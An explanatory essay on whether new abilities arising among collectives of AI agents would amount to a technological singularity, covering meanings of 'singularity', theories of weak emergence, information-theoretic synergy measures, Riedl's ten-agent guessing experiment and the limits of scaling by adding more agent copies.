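# Whether new properties arising between AI systems would amount to a singularity

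## The claim and the meanings of "singularity"

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) after which machine intelligence would grow so quickly, or so far exceed human intelligence, that earlier experience would not help predict events. In most accounts, a single machine becomes good enough at AI research to design a better machine, which designs a better one again, and before long people can no longer follow what is happening. In a rival account, many AI systems work with one another and with people, and the group may gain abilities that none of its members has. Those abilities would then bring about the singularity.

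*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, March 2026) gives the most compact version of the rival account. All three belong to Google's Paradigms of Intelligence research team, and they also published the paper in *Science*. They call the picture of one giant mind lifting itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong", mainly for a historical reason. In their reading, intelligence on Earth has gone through several "explosions", each of which came with a new social unit of thought and was not caused by better individual brains. They expect the next explosion to follow the same pattern.

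Their first example is primate intelligence, which they write rose with the size of the social group and not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let human knowledge build up over generations, an effect the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet. Writing, law and bureaucracy moved part of this shared intelligence out of people's heads and into institutions that outlast them. The clearest example is a Sumerian scribe who keeps grain accounts without understanding what they do for the wider economy. The accounting system as a whole is "functionally more intelligent" than the scribe.

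The scribe is a good example, because a Sumerian's brain was presumably no better than that of an ancestor who could not write, so the difference between their two societies must lie in organisation and clay tablets. The primates are a weaker example. That example draws on work by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, which links larger groups to a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. Group size and individual brains therefore grew together among primates, and we cannot tell from the history which of them was responsible for the change.

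Evans and colleagues see AI as continuing the series because large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, learn from the accumulated writing of human society. AI also brings something new, because a system can copy itself, give the copies different parts of a problem and recombine the results. A copy that gets stuck can start a smaller group of its own. They forecast that eight billion people will deal with hundreds of billions of such systems, and eventually trillions, in something that grows like a city. They therefore advise developers to put as much effort into institutions for AI systems, with defined roles like those of judge and attorney in a courtroom, as into the systems themselves.

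The paper's limited experimental evidence comes from inside single models. Members of the same group had earlier studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps often read like an argument among several parties who question and correct one another. By priming and amplifying this inner conversation, the researchers showed that it accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to argue with themselves, but the behavior increases when training rewards only correct answers.

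This is decent evidence that argument helps reasoning, but weaker evidence for the larger claim, since the whole debate takes place within one model. It may even count against that claim, because if a single model can contain a productive society, an intelligence explosion could start in a single machine.

### Agents, collectives and general intelligence

An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools and memory. A chatbot that answers one question is not an agent, but the same model is one when it repairs a program by reading the code, changing a line, running the tests and trying again until they pass. A collective is a set of agents, sometimes with people among them, whose actions depend on one another, and each agent in it is a member. Ten thousand agents that each translate a different book and never communicate are not a collective.

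Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, instead require it to match or exceed people on any task, and add that researchers have not agreed on what would count. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is a system or collective more capable than large organisations of people. The comparison is with organisations because they can already do things no individual can, such as design an airliner. If superintelligence only had to beat one clever person, ordinary human collectives would have reached it long ago, and the claim about AI collectives would be trivially true.

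Six months after the March paper, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) applied the same thinking to AGI in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*. The essay was published on the DeepMind Institute, a platform that researchers from Google and Google DeepMind started for ideas about a world with AGI. The platform's pieces are not Google's official view. They argue that AGI may arrive through "societies of agents" whose joint capacities exceed those of any one model, an outcome also called patchwork AGI. They also return to the comparison with biology and make it more strongly, likening the next intelligence explosion to major transitions in evolution, such as single cells joining into many-celled bodies.

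The September essay is more specific than the March paper about where a group's intelligence would lie. *Agent networks* (Neely, 2026), a commentary by an adviser on technology governance, quotes the essay as placing it in "the embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms of the scaffold". The scaffold is the software around the models that divides up the work, passes messages and checks results. The essay also treats even a single agent as a group in its own right, because it consists of models, tools and stored memories that work together only for a time. A further claim is that a well-organised set of models can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter. Experimenters can test this by giving both arrangements the same tasks and the same budget. If the group did better, that would show that organisation improves performance, but it would take further work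 to settle whether the group had a property that no member has or had only added up what its members could do.

*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists four routes from AGI to ASI: larger models with more data, a change of technological paradigm, better coordination among agents, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the work that produces better AI. The distinction between coordination and self-improvement matters for the meaning of "singularity", because a collective of AGIs could become superintelligent if its members learned to work together, even if nobody built a better model.

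### From Good's machine to the global brain

The single-machine story goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better machine than people can, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The same reasoning applies equally to a collective that designs better members, or a better way of organising the members it has.

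The idea that intelligence comes from a society is also older than the present systems. Ananthaswamy (2026), in *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, recalls *The Society of Mind* (1986), in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky explained the human mind as a crowd of small processes. Minsky called them agents, though each could do only simple things that need no thought. He claimed that, joined "in certain very special ways", they produce true intelligence. His claim is in one respect bolder than that of Evans and colleagues, since his agents are mindless on their own, whereas today's agents are already intelligent before they interact. It also requires the agents to be joined in the right way.

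Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did the most to popularize the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge listed several ways superhuman intelligence might arise: a single computer might achieve it, biologists might improve the human brain, people might link themselves very closely to computers, or large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. The idea that superhuman intelligence could arise from a group is therefore at least as old as the term's popularity. But "wake up" is a metaphor and doesn't specify what would have to change in a network.

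Francis Heylighen, a Belgian researcher in cybernetics, went further and argued that the group route was the only one. Heylighen had long worked on the "global brain", the idea that all the people on Earth and the technology connecting them form a self-organising network that processes information somewhat as a brain does. In 2012 Heylighen used this idea against the philosopher David Chalmers, who had defended a version of Good's argument two years earlier. Heylighen replied that intelligence depends on rich contact with the outside world and that a program rewriting itself in isolation has too little of it, so superhuman intelligence could appear only across the whole network of people, computers and other tools. The March 2026 paper reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, and can also cite large numbers of artificial agents that hold conversations and divide up tasks, which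 Heylighen could not.

### Four meanings of the word

People have been using the word "singularity" more loosely. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports how the heads of the leading AI companies used it this summer. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both said that we are in the singularity now, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed us in its "foothills". Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "the AI exponential". Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, and reports that the industry has not reached full recursive self-improvement. People still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computers. Altman and Musk seem to mean that a process has begun, while others use the word for the point the process leads to.

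Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, tried to clarify the term "singularity" after several years of organising debates between supporters and critics of the idea. The modern usage goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly spoke in the 1950s of a point "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Accounts since then differ on the causes, the timing, and whether superintelligence will belong to machines or to enhanced humans. Eden found that all the careful accounts share a common core, which he wrote as a formula: singularity = acceleration + discontinuity + superintelligence.

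The formula is useful as a description of what writers tend to bundle together, but less useful for judging a particular claim, because "discontinuity" covers both a turning point in history and a limit on what anyone can foresee. Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) had already separated some of the senses, distinguishing a loose one about rapid and unpredictable change, a moderate one about Good's intelligence explosion, and a strict one about infinity. Together, the two works give four meanings, each with its own test.

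| Meaning | Test |
|---|---|
| Infinity in finite time | Does the formula that fits the growth reach infinity at some definite date? |
| Intelligence explosion | Does each gain in AI make the next one larger or quicker, without more human effort? |
| Prediction horizon | Do informed forecasts about the time beyond the point do no better than guesses? |
| Break in human affairs | Do the main institutions of the earlier period stop working in any recognisable form? |

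In the mathematical sense, a singularity occurs when a quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. Chalmers gives an example in which computers double in speed with every two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The programs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to four years, and by then the speed has passed every finite value. Physical limits would stop this well before then, so in practice the test is how long the growth continues to fit such a formula, which is called hyperbolic growth. Ordinary exponential growth fails the test, however steep it looks, because a quantity that doubles every year is still finite on any date. Amodei's preferred phrase, taken literally, therefore rules out this meaning.

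This meaning is particularly difficult for Evans and colleagues to use, because they insist that intelligence has many dimensions and is not a single quantity that can be greater or less than the human amount. If so, intelligence has no single curve that could rise to infinity. Anyone applying this meaning to the group claim has to pick another quantity, such as economic output or the speed of research.

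Chalmers treated the intelligence explosion as the central meaning of "singularity". The argument is that human-level AI will arrive, that it will soon produce AI somewhat above the human level, and that this will produce AI far above it, unless some obstacle or disaster intervenes. It assumes that each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to create further intelligence; otherwise the sequence fizzles out. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam disputes this assumption in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), arguing that improvements in AI meet diminishing returns at every step, so even fully automated AI research would not necessarily run away. A collective of AI systems would meet this definition only if its new abilities included getting better at AI research, by enough to outrun those diminishing returns, so an exceptional ability to coordinate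 lorries would not qualify.

In Eden's explanation of the prediction horizon, people living before the arrival of superintelligence cannot foresee what follows, just as nobody outside a black hole can see past its event horizon. The analogy is imperfect, because an event horizon has a definite radius, while the limit of foresight depends on who is forecasting and what they want to know. Nor is every such limit called a singularity, since weather forecasts fail beyond a couple of weeks. Still, emergence contributes directly to this kind of horizon. If a collective has properties that its members lack, testing the members one at a time will not reveal those properties, and forecasts based on those tests will be wrong. Forecasters could respond by testing small collectives and extrapolating to large ones, and the horizon would be real only if that also failed.

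Von Neumann used "singularity" in the broadest sense, to mean a break in human affairs. Such a break does not strictly require superintelligence, since a large enough war could cause one. The group claim seems to fit this meaning best, because collectives of agents would enter the economy and government directly. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that thresholds in coordination, and not AI skill alone, trigger real economic transformation. If they are right, single models could score higher for years with only a modest effect on the economy, and then a small improvement in how agents work together could change it a great deal.

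The physicist Eric Chaisson supplies the main reason for caution about this meaning. As Eden reports, Chaisson accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity. On a cosmic scale, he sees no reason to rank this step above the earlier appearances of complex systems. This is also awkward for Evans and colleagues, who argue from precedent. A closer resemblance to language and writing would give them better reasons to expect the coming change but weaker reasons to call it singular.

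*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses the word in a fifth sense, defining a "social singularity" as a break in society caused by people *expecting* a technological singularity. This works like a bank run, in which depositors who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. People who think the AI threshold is near may mobilise for or against it, and the social singularity occurs once their response is strong enough to redirect the development or regulation of AI. The technological singularity may never follow, and Jedlička notes that alarm about it can lead people to prevent it. The term sounds close to the group claim, but a social singularity could occur without any interaction between AI systems, so it would not be evidence that collectives of agents had gained new properties.

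### Four premises

Neither the March paper nor the September essay sets its case out as a formal argument. To get from interacting agents to a singularity, though, one needs something like the following:

1. Interaction among agents gives a collective properties that no member has.
2. These properties are more than a larger amount of what the members could already do.
3. Their arrival breaks the trend of AI progress.
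4. A break of that kind deserves the name "singularity".

The first premise is the easiest to grant. In a weak sense it is trivially true, because a conversation has a length and a network has a shape, and no single agent has either. The premise is more interesting when the property is an ability, as with the grain accounts.

Sceptics object most strongly to the second premise. Interest in swarms of agents rose sharply after OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which observers widely attribute to some 10,000 agents working in parallel. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) distinguishes speed from intelligence. More agents solve many problems sooner, but on harder problems the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Naam admits that the data are thin and that the returns could change. If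 the distinction holds, a million agents would work very fast but would not form a new kind of mind. Proponents can reply that a crowd of identical copies is a poor example of a society. Evans and colleagues put their hopes in hierarchy, specialisation and structured disagreement, though they acknowledge that hardly anyone has applied the research on human teams to AI reasoning.

The third premise has the least support. The March paper contains no measure of progress, so it establishes no trend that could be broken. The premise also does not follow from the first two. Suppose that collectives do have abilities of a new kind, and that these improve a little each month as engineers learn to organise agents. AI progress would then continue at its old rate, with better organisation as one of its causes. An argument for a break needs evidence of a jump far above what the past trend predicted,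 and a reason to expect coordination to improve suddenly rather than gradually.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on which of the four meanings of "singularity" the speaker intends. A one-off jump in what collectives of AI systems can do might invalidate forecasts and disrupt institutions. It would be an intelligence explosion only if it led to further improvement, and capability would still be far from infinite.

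Evans and colleagues don't help much in choosing among the meanings, because their descriptions of the change are hard to reconcile. They call their vision "evolutionary" and write that the next intelligence explosion will grow out of interactions between people and agents, which puts it in the future. A few lines later, they write that "the intelligence explosion is already here", in the debates inside reasoning models and in the way professionals now work with AI.

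On a charitable reading, "explosion" describes how much changes in the end. The earlier explosions on the list were slow for anyone living through them. Writing took thousands of years to reach most of humanity, and it looks explosive only compared with the far longer time before it. A process like that can be both evolutionary and already under way. But this reading gives up the speed that made the word alarming in Good's version, and with it most of the connection to a singularity.

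It also changes what would count as evidence. A future explosion is something to watch for, but if one is already here, the record must show that AI progress sped up when reasoning models and networks of agents came into use.

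## How to tell a group property from a sum of its members

Ten people can lift a car that none of them could lift alone, but the lift is only ten forces added together, and anyone who had measured each person's strength could have predicted it. For the group claim to hold, a collective of agents must have some ability that comes from the way its members interact and is not just more of what they could already do. Philosophers have argued since the 1920s about how to make this distinction, and since 2010 information theory has offered a way to quantify it.

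### Weak and strong emergence

It is much too broad to define an emergent property as one that the whole has and its parts lack. Filing cabinets and decks of cards have plenty of such properties, as Chalmers noted in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002). He distinguished two narrower ideas, which he took up again in *Strong and weak emergence* (2006). A phenomenon is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the facts about it from the facts about its parts, even in principle. It is weakly emergent if the facts about it do follow from the facts about its parts but would surprise someone who knows only the rules that the parts obey.

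The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Weak Emergence* (1997), defined the weak kind more strictly, without relying on anyone's surprise. A property of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the parts and their starting conditions "but only by simulation", that is, by running the system step by step. His main example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. Under its one rule, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are.

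Some patterns in the game can be predicted without simulation. In a square of four living cells, each cell has three living neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two, so the square never changes. The R pentomino, a pattern of five cells, scatters debris and sends out small travelling patterns called gliders. Nobody has found a way to tell whether it will grow for ever except by running it, which shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps. Even an infinitely fast calculator would have to go through those steps, so Bedau considers the need to simulate a fact about the system, not about human limits.

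Strong emergence would have far more radical consequences, because physics would need extra fundamental laws to connect the parts with the whole. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red. Bedau criticises a version in which the whole also has causal power over its parts that does not come from them. He finds this "uncomfortably like magic" and of no apparent use to science, since its defenders kept citing the same papers from about 25 years earlier.

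The group claim requires only weak emergence. Everything a collective of AI agents does follows from the models, the software that connects them, the random numbers they draw and the input they receive from people and websites. With a complete record of these, an engineer could in principle replay the run and see the same ability appear. Strong emergence might matter to whether a collective was conscious, but a collective could transform the economy whether or not it was conscious.

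Even a single language model is weakly emergent by Bedau's definition, because nobody can work out its answer to a hard question except by running it. The definition therefore does not distinguish a collective from its members. *Setting the Demons Loose* argues that computational irreducibility, the lack of any short cut to running a system step by step, guarantees neither unpredictability nor emergence. A mechanic can predict the pressure in a tyre even though nobody can calculate the path of every air molecule in it.

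The Game of Life has regularities of this kind too. One usually can't tell without running a random pattern whether it will soon produce a glider. But one can run many patterns, measure how often gliders appear, and state the frequency as a law. Researchers might find similar laws for collectives of agents long before they could explain them, which would move any prediction horizon further into the future.

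### When the whole is only a sum

A better test for the group claim would separate abilities that depend on organisation from abilities that do not. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, approaches this from the opposite side, by defining what it takes for a whole to be nothing more than the sum of its parts. A property of that kind meets four conditions:

1. It stays the same when someone swaps parts with one another or with equivalent parts from elsewhere.
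2. Adding or removing parts changes its amount but not its kind.
3. It stays the same when someone takes the system apart and puts the parts back together in another arrangement.
4. The parts contribute linearly, so that none of them strengthens or weakens the contribution of another.

Mass meets all four conditions. A car's mass does not change if a mechanic swaps its front and rear wheels. Removing a door reduces the car's mass by the mass of the door. A heap of all the parts weighs as much as the car, and the engine weighs the same with or without a gearbox beside it. The car's ability to drive fails the test, because a heap of the same parts cannot drive.

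If ten agents each translate a different book, the number of pages they finish in a day is the sum of their individual outputs, as long as they do not slow one another down. Now suppose that one agent writes a program, another tests it and a third decides which faults to fix. Swapping their roles may ruin the result if they differ in skill, and removing the tester changes what kind of work the team can do, not just how much.

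Wimsatt counts a property as emergent if it fails at least one of the four conditions, which he regards as close to what most scientists mean by the word. An emergent property in this sense can still have a complete mechanical explanation. The drawback is that hardly any property meets all four conditions. In a later paper, Wimsatt observed that nearly all the known properties that do are conserved physical quantities, and that the conditions may not be fully independent of one another. Failing a condition is therefore ordinary, and it need not be an improvement. If the ten translators share a computer that slows down under load, together they finish less than ten times what one would finish alone, so their total output is a group property even though sharing the computer has slowed them down.

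Researchers can also mistake a group property for a sum of its members. Additivity may hold approximately over a narrow range, and Wimsatt warns against extrapolating beyond that range. Even if the outputs of five agents add up, those of five hundred may not. The conditions work best as a list of experiments: exchanging members, removing some, and breaking up the group and reassembling it. These are much easier to carry out on AI agents than on people, because researchers can copy the agents and restart them from the same point.

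### Splitting information into parts

Information theory gives a quantity rather than a pass or fail result, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X;Y), is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. If Y is a fair coin toss, the mutual information is 1 bit when X is a perfect record of that toss and 0 when X is a separate toss.

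Now take two sources, X₁ and X₂, and one target, Y. The sources might be the actions of two agents, and the target might be whether their group succeeds. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the information that the two sources carry about the target into four parts. Redundancy (Red) is information that each source carries on its own. Each source may also carry unique information (Un₁ and Un₂), which the other lacks. Synergy (Syn) is information that is available only from both together. The total is

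I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

and each source alone gives the redundant part plus its own unique part:

I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂

Researchers can estimate the three quantities on the left from data. That leaves three equations with four unknowns, so they also need a rule for one unknown, usually redundancy. The simplest is the minimum rule, which sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y).

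Two extreme cases need no such rule, provided that none of the four parts can be negative. In the first, X₁ and X₂ are fair, independent bits and Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Someone who sees only one of the bits learns nothing about Y, because the other is equally likely to match it or not. Redundancy and both unique parts must therefore be zero. Together, the two bits determine Y, so they give 1 bit of information about it, all of which is synergy.

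In the second case, Y is a fair bit and both sources are copies of it. Each source gives 1 bit about Y, and together they still give only 1 bit. Since neither copy adds anything to the other, the unique parts and the synergy are zero and the whole bit is redundancy.

| Case | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
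| Two copies of one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without the full decomposition, synergy and redundancy can cancel out. By the equations above, subtracting what the sources give separately from what they give together yields only synergy minus redundancy. Williams and Beer construct a case with half a bit of each, where the difference is zero. The usual extension of this measure to three sources is even less helpful, because it equals +1 bit both for the exclusive-or of three bits, which is pure synergy, and for three copies of one bit, which is pure redundancy. The full decomposition keeps the two apart but soon becomes unmanageable, with more than 5 × 10²² parts for eight sources.

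A sum can also have synergy. If you toss two fair coins, the number of heads is a simple sum. Each coin alone gives half a bit of information about that number, and both together give one and a half bits, so at least half a bit must be synergy, whatever rule one chooses for redundancy. Synergy therefore shows that no single part gives all the information about the total, but not that the parts affect one another.

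### Three tests for a group of agents

Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that synergy should be the criterion for all claims of emergence in AI. They call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This definition is largely unrelated to the "emergent abilities" that single models seem to gain abruptly as they grow. Their paper describes three tests, each of which relates a group's current state to its state a little later.

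The emergence capacity test measures synergy between two agents at a time. The sources are what each agent is doing now, and the target is what the pair does next. Researchers take the median score across all pairs (45 in a group of ten). They don't have to decide which property of the group matters, but the test misses any synergy that appears only among three or more agents.

The unique information test starts from a chosen group variable, such as the centre of a flock of birds. The variable passes if it carries information about the flock's future that the individual birds do not. This is the most rigorous of the tests in theory, but it requires the full statistics of all the parts, which are very hard to obtain for all but small groups.

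The practical score is much easier to calculate. For a group variable V and members X₁ to Xₙ, it is

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − [I(X₁ now; V later) + … + I(Xₙ now; V later)]

The first term measures how well the group variable predicts its own future, and the bracket adds up how well each member predicts that same future. A positive score is supposed to indicate synergy.

Both negative and positive scores can mislead. Suppose each of ten agents carries the same 0.2 bits about the group's future. The group has that information only once, but the bracket counts it ten times and subtracts 2 bits. A negative score is therefore inconclusive, as Riedl and Rosas acknowledge. They also warn about positive scores when the members individually carry almost no information. The bracket is then close to zero, and the score measures only how predictable the chosen group variable is.

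The practical score can give a false positive even for a very simple group. For example, two agents that never communicate might each pick 0 or 1 at random and repeat that choice in the next round. Their total, V, perfectly predicts its own value in the next round, which amounts to 1.5 bits of information. Each agent's choice alone provides 0.5 bits about that value, so the practical score is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = +0.5.

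The emergence capacity test does no better here if it uses the minimum rule. Each agent gives 1 bit about the pair's next state, and both together give 2. The rule sets redundancy to 1 bit, which leaves no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. But these agents share nothing and do not influence each other, so the sensible answer is 1 bit of unique information from each and no synergy. Riedl and Rosas note that the minimum rule can find redundancy between unrelated sources, and they advise researchers to try their software on cases with known answers. A positive score means little without a comparison to the score of a similar group whose members do not coordinate.

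### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied the capacity test and the practical score to a guessing game. Ten agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see one another's guesses and do not know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

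If all the agents make the same guess, they usually fail. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 137. The total is 130 when everyone guesses 13 and 140 when everyone guesses 14, and the group can swing between the two indefinitely. It succeeds only if some agents guess differently from the others, for instance if three stay at 13 while seven move to 14.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and advised the agents to search by halving the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who loves classical music. The third prompt kept the characters and told the agents to consider what others might guess and to complement them. Riedl calls this the theory-of-mind condition, after psychology's term for reasoning about what other people think.

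Success rates did not differ significantly among the three prompts. About a third of the groups showed significant synergy on the emergence capacity test: 37% under the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% in the theory-of-mind condition. On the practical score, 3.5% of individual groups passed a threshold that about 5% should pass by chance. The evidence for synergy on that score therefore depends on pooling the groups, whose typical score was above zero under all three prompts.

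To check whether coordination was responsible, Riedl simulated agents that each search independently by halving the range, and removed from the data whatever this behaviour could explain. The practical scores remained positive. The results of the capacity test were less stable. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three size classes instead of the main analysis's two, only the theory-of-mind groups still showed significant synergy (p = 0.025, a result that chance alone would produce one time in forty). With a simpler correction for trends over time, the other two conditions showed significant synergy and theory of mind did not. Riedl blames sparse data for that failure and trusts the stricter comparison. That is reasonable, but the finding isn't firm yet, because it depends on which correction is used.

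The result for stability is much clearer. For each trio of agents, Riedl measured how much of the uncertainty about the group's next error is removed by knowing the trio's current guesses. This share was close to zero under the plain and persona prompts. It rose sharply in the theory-of-mind condition (p = 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴), which Riedl interprets as the change from a collection of individuals to a group.

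However, the change was more towards alignment than synergy. Trios predicted the error no better than their best pair, which suggests that the agents were aligning with the shared feedback. But they also kept more distinct habits, with some tending to guess high and others low. Having a character helped to set agents apart, but which characters a group received made no detectable difference.

Synergy and redundancy together predicted whether a group would hit its target (p = 0.014), but neither did on its own. Riedl estimated that each increased the benefit of the other by about 27%. This fits the example above, where all ten agents have to settle around 13 or 14 and then must not all make the same choice. Riedl analyzed only the first ten rounds because groups that fail play for longer and have more time to develop elaborate patterns, which could make synergy look harmful. The finding is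 still a correlation from one game. Riedl also tested for a causal path from the theory-of-mind prompt through synergy to success, but the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

Riedl repeated the game with four other models. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 solved it in 51% to 75% of cases, depending on the prompt, while the small Llama 3.1 8B never did better than 14%. Qwen3 reasons at length before it answers, and its agents often reasoned that the others might have changed their guesses, could not work out how, and kept reconsidering their own. Riedl made them more reliable by telling them to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once. All five models are now well behind the best available, so the success rates are a poor guide to how current agents would do.

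The experiment does not show that a group is better than one agent, and Riedl did not intend it to. A single agent that could name any total from 0 to 500 would need at most nine guesses. In preliminary runs with groups of 3 to 15, each additional member reduced the odds of success by about 8%. Because the game requires coordination by design, it is useful for studying how agents coordinate but not for judging whether teams can beat their best member.

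### How much depends on the choice of measure

A sceptic can object that the amount of synergy depends partly on the measure one chooses. Take an AND gate, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. With two fair, independent inputs, each input alone gives 0.31 bits of information about the output, and both together give 0.81. Under the minimum rule, 0.50 bits of this is synergy. Riedl and Rosas analyse the same gate with a stricter measure, which counts only what one could disclose about the output without revealing anything about either input, and get 0.31 bits. Both measures find synergy in the gate, but for the two agents that merely repeat themselves, whether there is any synergy depends on the rule chosen.

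More theory may not settle the matter. Specialists have proposed many rules for redundancy, and some of the properties they want in a rule are incompatible. In *Reconsidering unique information*, Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proved that a well-regarded way of splitting the information from two sources does not extend to Williams and Beer's full scheme for more sources without making some of the parts negative, which that scheme was meant to avoid. They add that the measures for two sources keep a clear meaning. However, a collective of agents usually has more than two members.

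Researchers also choose the group variable. In the guessing game it was the group's error, but it could equally have been the spread of the guesses, and a group might show synergy about one and not the other.

Riedl and Rosas accept that the theory does not determine the parts, the target, the timescale or the redundancy rule. They say researchers should justify these choices on other grounds, report them, and check whether their findings hold under different ones. They point out that the guessing experiment used three different targets and two redundancy rules. They also reply that simpler measures do not avoid the problem, because those measures mix synergy with redundancy, so a reader cannot tell which one a group has.

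This is good advice, but the experiment only partly follows it. Its two redundancy rules are closely related. One is the minimum rule, and the other is Williams and Beer's original rule, which takes a minimum for each outcome of the target and then averages. Both give a full bit of synergy for the agents that repeat themselves. The equations imply that the minimum rule makes emergence easier to claim, although Riedl describes it as conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy. A higher figure for redundancy lowers both unique parts by the same amount, and since the total is fixed, synergy has to go up. In their own guidelines, Riedl and Rosas ask for a second rule from a different family, which could give a different result from the first.

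### What synergy can establish

If better measurements confirm synergy in a collective of agents, and comparison with uncoordinated groups rules out a false positive, that would establish the first premise of the group claim, which is that through interaction the collective has something no member has. But a single exclusive-or gate, a tiny component of an ordinary computer chip, also has synergy, and as much of it as a one-bit output allows. Chalmers mentions this gate as a case where the properties of the whole follow too obviously from the parts to be called "emergent". Riedl likewise cautions that such structure arises in very simple systems, including basic models of contagion, and does not imply sophisticated thought.

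Synergy also doesn't measure power. One bit of synergy about a coin toss counts as much as one bit about whether a drug is safe. A group could have a lot of synergy and be useless, or be powerful with very little because each member is powerful. A high score on one date wouldn't show whether AI progress had sped up or whether the group could build better successors. Synergy can therefore support the claim that a group property exists, but it cannot show that the property amounts to a singularity.

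It does not fully establish the second premise either, because a plain total such as the number of heads can show synergy. Researchers would also need to intervene in the ways Wimsatt's conditions suggest. If a collective keeps its ability after they swap its members' roles or cut the channels between members, the ability probably did not come from the collective's organisation.

Mathematically, perfectly synchronized clones can provide only redundant information, as Riedl and Rosas explain. A thousand copies of a model that receive the same input and return the same output are another case of the copied bit. Such a group is robust because it can lose a member without losing any information, whereas losing either input to an exclusive-or removes all information about its output. Copies of one model can have synergy only if something first makes them behave differently, such as separate inputs,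 separate memories, assigned roles or chance.

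## What more copies can do without new organisation

When 10,000 agents solve a problem that one agent had failed to solve, the simplest explanation is their number, just as someone who buys 10,000 lottery tickets is more likely to win than someone who buys one. Scaling by number, which means adding agents without changing their organisation, could therefore produce impressive results that do not depend on interaction between the agents. How much it can achieve depends mostly on whether anyone can check the answers and whether the copies make the same mistakes.

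### Repeated attempts with a checker

Suppose that n agents try a problem independently, that each has a probability p of solving it, and that a reliable checker recognises a correct answer. The group fails only if every member fails, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a 2% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of 100 agents working independently will solve it is about 87%. The group looks far more capable than its members, although each agent does exactly what it would have done alone. If each agent's chance is zero, the group's chance is also zero, however many agents there are.

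For an even chance of success, a group needs about 0.7/p attempts, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. That is 35 attempts when p is 0.02 and nearly 700,000 when p is one in a million. For example, it is easy to check whether a combination opens a padlock with ten dials, but if 10,000 people each try one combination, the chance that any of them opens it is one in a million. Every extra dial cuts that chance by another factor of ten. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, points out that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess. The gains came from cleverer search, which raises p.

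The formula may also explain why extra agents seem to help less on harder problems, as Naam argues. If open problems are spread evenly over powers of ten in difficulty, with as many having a p near one in a thousand as near one in ten thousand, each tenfold increase in agents brings the same number of new problems within reach. Going from 1 agent to 10 would then add as many problems as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

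Copies of one model can do worse than this, because they tend to fail on the same problems. Suppose 2% is an average, and each agent has a 4% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. A hundred agents would then solve about 49% of the problems, not 87%, and a million agents would solve 50%.

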